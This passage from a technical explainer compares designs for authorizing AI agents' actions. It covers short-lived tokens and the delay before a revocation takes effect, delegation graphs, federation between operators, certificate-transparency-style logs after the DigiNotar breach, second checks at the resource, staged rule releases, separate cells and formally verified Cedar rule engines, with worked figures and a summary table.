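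Whatever the token format, a tool that verifies tokens offline cannot detect a revocation until it receives word of it. If an administrator revokes a token at 10:01 and the tool checks it at 10:02, before any message has arrived, the tool must give the same answer as if the token had not been revoked. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design in which an agent can carry a pass for one exact request, does not claim to provide immediate revocation offline. It notes that tools using Biscuit also need to receive information about which tokens have been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which tokens last about five minutes and agents must keep renewing them, and illustrates it with a travel booking.

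### Five minutes of outage or 3,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes ten calls a second and has just renewed a five-minute token when an administrator revokes its authority. Until the token expires, the agent can make up to

10 × 300 = 3,000

more calls. The same five minutes are also the longest outage of the issuer that the agent can work through.

| How tools verify the agent's authority | Longest outage the agent can work through | Most calls after revocation | Load on the central server from 10,000 such agents |
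|---|---|---|---|
| Central check of every call | None | 0 | 100,000 requests a second |
| 30-second token | 30 seconds | 300 | About 333 a second |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 3,000 | About 33 a second |
| One-hour token | 1 hour | 36,000 | About 3 a second |

Most agents would do worse than the second column. If they renew their tokens only at expiry, a five-minute token has two and a half minutes left on average when an outage begins, and half of the agents stop before then. Renewing earlier helps. If a token lasts L minutes and the agent replaces it every r minutes, at least L − r minutes always remain, so working through an outage of D minutes requires

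L ≥ D + r

An agent that renews its token every minute therefore needs tokens that last six minutes to be sure of working through a five-minute outage. That longer lifetime raises the number of calls the agent could make after revocation to 3,600.

Short-lived tokens are useful for brief faults, such as the freezes of 30 to 120 seconds that some LiteLLM customers experienced. To cover a three-hour outage, a token would have to last three hours, and a hijacked agent could make 108,000 calls in that time.

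The number of calls matters less than what each call does. Three thousand calendar lookups would be a privacy problem, but 3,000 transfers of $450 would move $1.35 million. So a company can accept tokens that last five minutes for reading data and require a central check for every payment.

A thief can still use a short-lived token before it expires. In February, Booth and colleagues were still asking companies how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The August post from NIST recommends short-lived, tightly scoped tokens that work for only one service. It also recommends binding each token to a key the agent holds, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing the details of the original request down a chain of agents so that authority narrows as they delegate.

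A company can instead keep the delegations themselves in a central store. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to an existing permission system by recording each delegation as a link in a graph. A sub-agent may open a document only if three things hold when it asks:

- some person has permission to open the document;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the sub-agent;
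- the sub-agent has an active session whose scope covers the document.

Ibrahim and Li prove that every permission an agent receives meets these conditions, and that adding agents doesn't change people's own permissions. If an administrator deletes one link in a chain of any length, every agent that depended on it loses access at the next check, which isn't possible with offline tokens.

Tests of the design used synthetic data modeled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, 30% longer than without agents. The mean was 2.2 times as long as without agents, so a minority of checks were much slower. Some of the difference may come from updates, which only the version with agents had to handle. Everything ran on a single computer, so the tests did not show what happens when the central store fails.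 The guarantee depends on every call passing through an enforcement point.

### Federation between operators

Companies that trade with each other rarely want one of them to run authorization for all. In a federation, each operator runs its own service and recognizes the others' credentials. Suppose a parts supplier lets a manufacturer's purchasing agent place orders. The supplier first records the manufacturer as an accepted token issuer and stores its public key. When the agent presents a token, the supplier's server verifies the signature with that key, matches the agent to a role the supplier has defined, and applies the supplier's own rules.

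An outage at the manufacturer stops its agents but doesn't affect the supplier's other customers. A wrong rule at the manufacturer may let its agent request too many parts, but the supplier's limits still apply.

A thief who steals the manufacturer's signing key can pose as any of its agents at every partner. The harm stays within those agents' permissions only if each partner accepts the key solely for the manufacturer's agents. Microsoft's software failed to enforce a similar limit in 2023, when it accepted a consumer key for business mailboxes. This limit matters more as a federation grows, because a key theft becomes more likely. If each of 30 partners has an independent 1% chance of having its key stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

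Federation also takes a lot of coordination. If thirty companies each make a separate agreement with every other company, they need 435 agreements. They can avoid this by enrolling with a common authority that vouches for all of them, but that authority's key then becomes a shared component. South suggests OpenID Federation and systems based on X.509 certificates to let agents work across organizations without a central identity provider.

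Federation also weakens control. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, members of a federation lose the "unilateral reach" over the whole system that one organization has when it governs every agent, and their conflicting incentives cause new failures. For instance, the manufacturer can stop issuing tokens to a faulty purchasing agent, but it can't make the supplier cancel orders that the supplier is willing to fill.

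### DigiNotar and public logs

The web has long relied on a federation of this kind. Many separate organizations, called certificate authorities, issue the certificates that browsers use to verify a website's identity. In 2011, nearly any authority could issue a certificate for any website.

That July, an intruder at DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, issued a certificate for Google's domains. Investigators eventually counted 531 fraudulent certificates. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar detected the break-in on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites.

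To contain the break-in, browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, including genuine ones that Dutch government websites depended on. This caused an outage for honest customers, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to expose such certificates sooner. It works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to public logs.
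2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
3. The website presents its certificate with the receipts, and the browser rejects a certificate that has too few. Chrome has required this for new certificates since 2018.
4. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates that they never requested.

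A certificate log is stored as a Merkle tree so that changes to old entries can be detected. A hash, a short fingerprint of some data, covers each pair of entries. Another hash covers each pair of those hashes, and so on up to a single hash at the top. Changing an old entry changes the top hash, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of that hash can detect the change. To prove that a log of a billion entries contains a particular certificate, its operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. In 2015, Google used these logs to discover that Symantec, a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

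An issuer of agents' credentials could publish them in the same way. If tools rejected every token without a receipt, a thief with a stolen signing key could use forged tokens only by putting them in a public log. A log with a 24-hour delay wouldn't prevent the first 3,000 calls. But the intruders at Microsoft had access for at least six weeks, and a company that found unfamiliar tokens in its employees' names could have raised the alarm much earlier.

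Public logging is harder for agents than for websites because of volume and privacy. Ten thousand agents with five-minute tokens generate 2.88 million tokens a day, and a public list would reveal whose agents use which services. Logging issuers' keys and the grants that last for weeks, with hashes in place of names, would be more practical. Logs don't help detect wrong rules, because a token issued under a wrong rule looks genuine. They can also cause outages, because an issuer that can't obtain log receipts can't issue usable tokens.

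### A second check at the resource

A gateway may permit a harmful call because its rule is wrong or because an intruder controls it. The service that holds the money or data can still stop the call if it runs its own checks. For a payment, the gateway checks the agent's permissions and forwards the request with a token for that payment. The payment service verifies the token, looks up the supplier in its own records and applies its own ceiling of, say, $5,000, which the finance department maintains separately. If someone has typed $10,000 instead of $1,000 into the gateway's rule, the gateway approves an $8,000 payment, but the payment service rejects it.

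The benefit depends on how separate the two checks are. Suppose the gateway wrongly permits 2% of harmful requests, and the second check misses 10% of those. If the errors are independent, 0.2% of harmful requests succeed. But suppose a quarter of the gateway's errors come from something that both checks share, such as a memo with the wrong limit. The share that succeeds is then

2% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.65%

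or more than three times as many.

Microsoft's system applies five layers of rules, covering the platform, the tool, the function, its arguments and the circumstances of the call. An agent also can't do anything the person it works for isn't allowed to do. Malik and colleagues found that most refusals came from the rules on arguments, which supports placing some checks close to the operation. However, a single engine evaluates all five layers, so one bug could defeat them all. That bug wouldn't affect a payment service with its own software and records.

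An intruder can still defeat the second check if the gateway holds a credential with unlimited power over the resource, because the payment service would then have no grounds to refuse. The second check makes outages more frequent, because both the gateway and the payment service must permit each payment. People also have to maintain two sets of limits, and somebody will eventually forget to update the second set when the finance director approves a higher limit.

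### Releasing rules in stages

Large software companies rarely release new code everywhere at once, and they can introduce authorization rules gradually too. The central team begins with a shadow run, in which the decision point evaluates each request under both the old and the new rule, acts on the old rule's answer and records any difference. The team then applies the new rule to one application, later to ten and finally to all 100, and restores the old rule if something looks wrong.

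Suppose staff notice the $10,000 mistake six hours after it takes effect. The rule would have been in force for 600 application-hours if it went to all 100 applications at once, but only six if it went to one application first.

People rarely complain about permissions granted by mistake, so staff may notice nothing during a small trial. If the $10,000 limit leads to one bad payment in every 1,000 application-hours, a 24-hour trial in one application has only a 2.4% chance of producing one. The shadow run is more informative because it records every payment that would no longer need approval, including harmless ones. A reviewer who sees a list of payments between $1,000 and $10,000 has a good chance of noticing the extra zero in the limit.

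Staged rollouts have to cover rules and data as well as code. Google's covered only code. In Microsoft's system, a newly approved rule takes effect in under 30 seconds, which helps close security holes quickly but is risky if the rule contains a typo.

Urgent changes can't wait for several stages, so they need a route that releases them immediately. It is safer to reserve this route for canceling named agents than to open it to every change that only removes permissions, because a mistaken rule could remove everyone's permissions and cause an outage.

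### Separate cells for regions or customers

An operator can also divide the service permanently into cells, one for each region or group of customers. Each cell has its own servers, database, rules and keys, and handles requests without depending on any other cell. An outage or a stolen key then affects only one cell.

The earlier model with 100 applications gives a rough idea of the value. Ten cells of ten applications, each with an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, cause the same two application failures a year on average as a single layer. But when harm grows with the square of the number that fail together, the score is

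10² × (10 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.2²) = 23.6

compared with 200 for the single layer and 109 for 100 separate checks.

Real cells can fail together because they usually run the same code under the same administrators. Suppose each cell still has a 2% chance of failing, but a fifth of that risk comes from an event that hits all ten at once. The score rises to about 58, still well below the alternatives, and the common event accounts for 40 of those points. The operator therefore gains more from preventing common events than from adding cells. For example, it could require separate administrator accounts for each cell and refuse to update two cells on the same day.

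Cells cost money to run, and an agent that works in several needs credentials for each. Like local decision points, cells have no shared running total.

### Verifying the rule engine

Cells that run the same rule engine also have the same bugs. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing authorization rules, is a well-documented attempt to remove such bugs before release. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each Cedar rule permits or forbids certain actions by certain parties on certain resources, and can include conditions. A rule for the finance agent could look like this:

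```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"finance",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource
) when { context.amount <= 1000 };
```

A validator checks the rule against a schema, which lists the types of party, action and resource in the application. If someone misspells "amount", the validator reports the error before the rule takes effect.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how the developers check the engine. They write a short, readable model of each component in Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs, and prove that the model has the properties they want. They then run the model and the production engine, which is written in Rust, on many randomly generated inputs and look for differences in their answers. While building the model and proving that the validator was sound, the developers found and fixed four bugs.

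The model is a second implementation, but unlike the voting programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, Cedar's model runs only during testing, so it adds no delay to an agent's calls and can't cause an outage. As in that experiment, though, both versions can contain the same mistake.

Random tests can also miss rare differences. If the model and the engine disagree on one in 100 million random inputs, 100 million tests have a 37% chance of missing the disagreement. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) removes this gap by generating the enforcement code from the specification and proving that the two match, but its method supports a narrower range of rules than Cedar. The paper acknowledges that both methods move trust to another part of the system without eliminating it.

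A verified engine would still apply the mistaken $10,000 limit, because it is valid Cedar. But Cedar's design does help people catch accidental changes. Its developers kept the language simple enough to translate completely into logic, so a tool can compare two sets of rules across every possible request. *Cedar* (2024) gives the example of confirming that permissions stay the same when someone reorganizes the rules. If a developer adds a zero to the limit while tidying the file, the comparison will show that the new rules permit payments the old ones did not. If the director had asked for a higher limit, everyone would expect a difference, and a person would still have to check the number.

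Verification also requires specialists, and it can't protect credentials or keep servers running. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and permission frameworks for agents third.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Outage | Break-in | Wrong rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules, local decisions | Agents keep working under the last rules | Contained to one application, unless the intruder can sign rules | Spreads everywhere, unless separate teams own the rules | Slower revocation and no common totals |
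| Tokens that tools verify locally | Agents keep working until their tokens expire | Worse, because a hijacked agent keeps its access until expiry | No effect | Up to 3,000 calls after revocation in the five-minute example |
| Federation | Contained to one operator's agents | Contained if partners restrict what each issuer can vouch for | Contained if partners apply their own rules | Many agreements and less control over partners |
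| Public logs | Slightly worse, because issuers depend on the logs | Reveals forged credentials, often after some harm | No effect | Volume, privacy and the work of monitoring |
| Second check at the resource | Worse, because both checks must work | Contained if the gateway's credentials are narrow | Contained if the second rule has a separate source | Two sets of rules to maintain |
| Staged release | Contained if a rule change caused it | Little effect | Contained if someone notices the error early | Delay to urgent changes |
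| Separate cells | Contained to one cell | Contained to one cell, unless the intruder controls the operator | Contained if each cell gets its rules separately | Duplicate systems and no common totals |
| Verified rule engine | Prevents some crashes | Removes some bugs that attackers could use | Reveals accidental changes, but not a wrong intention | Specialist work and a simpler rule language |
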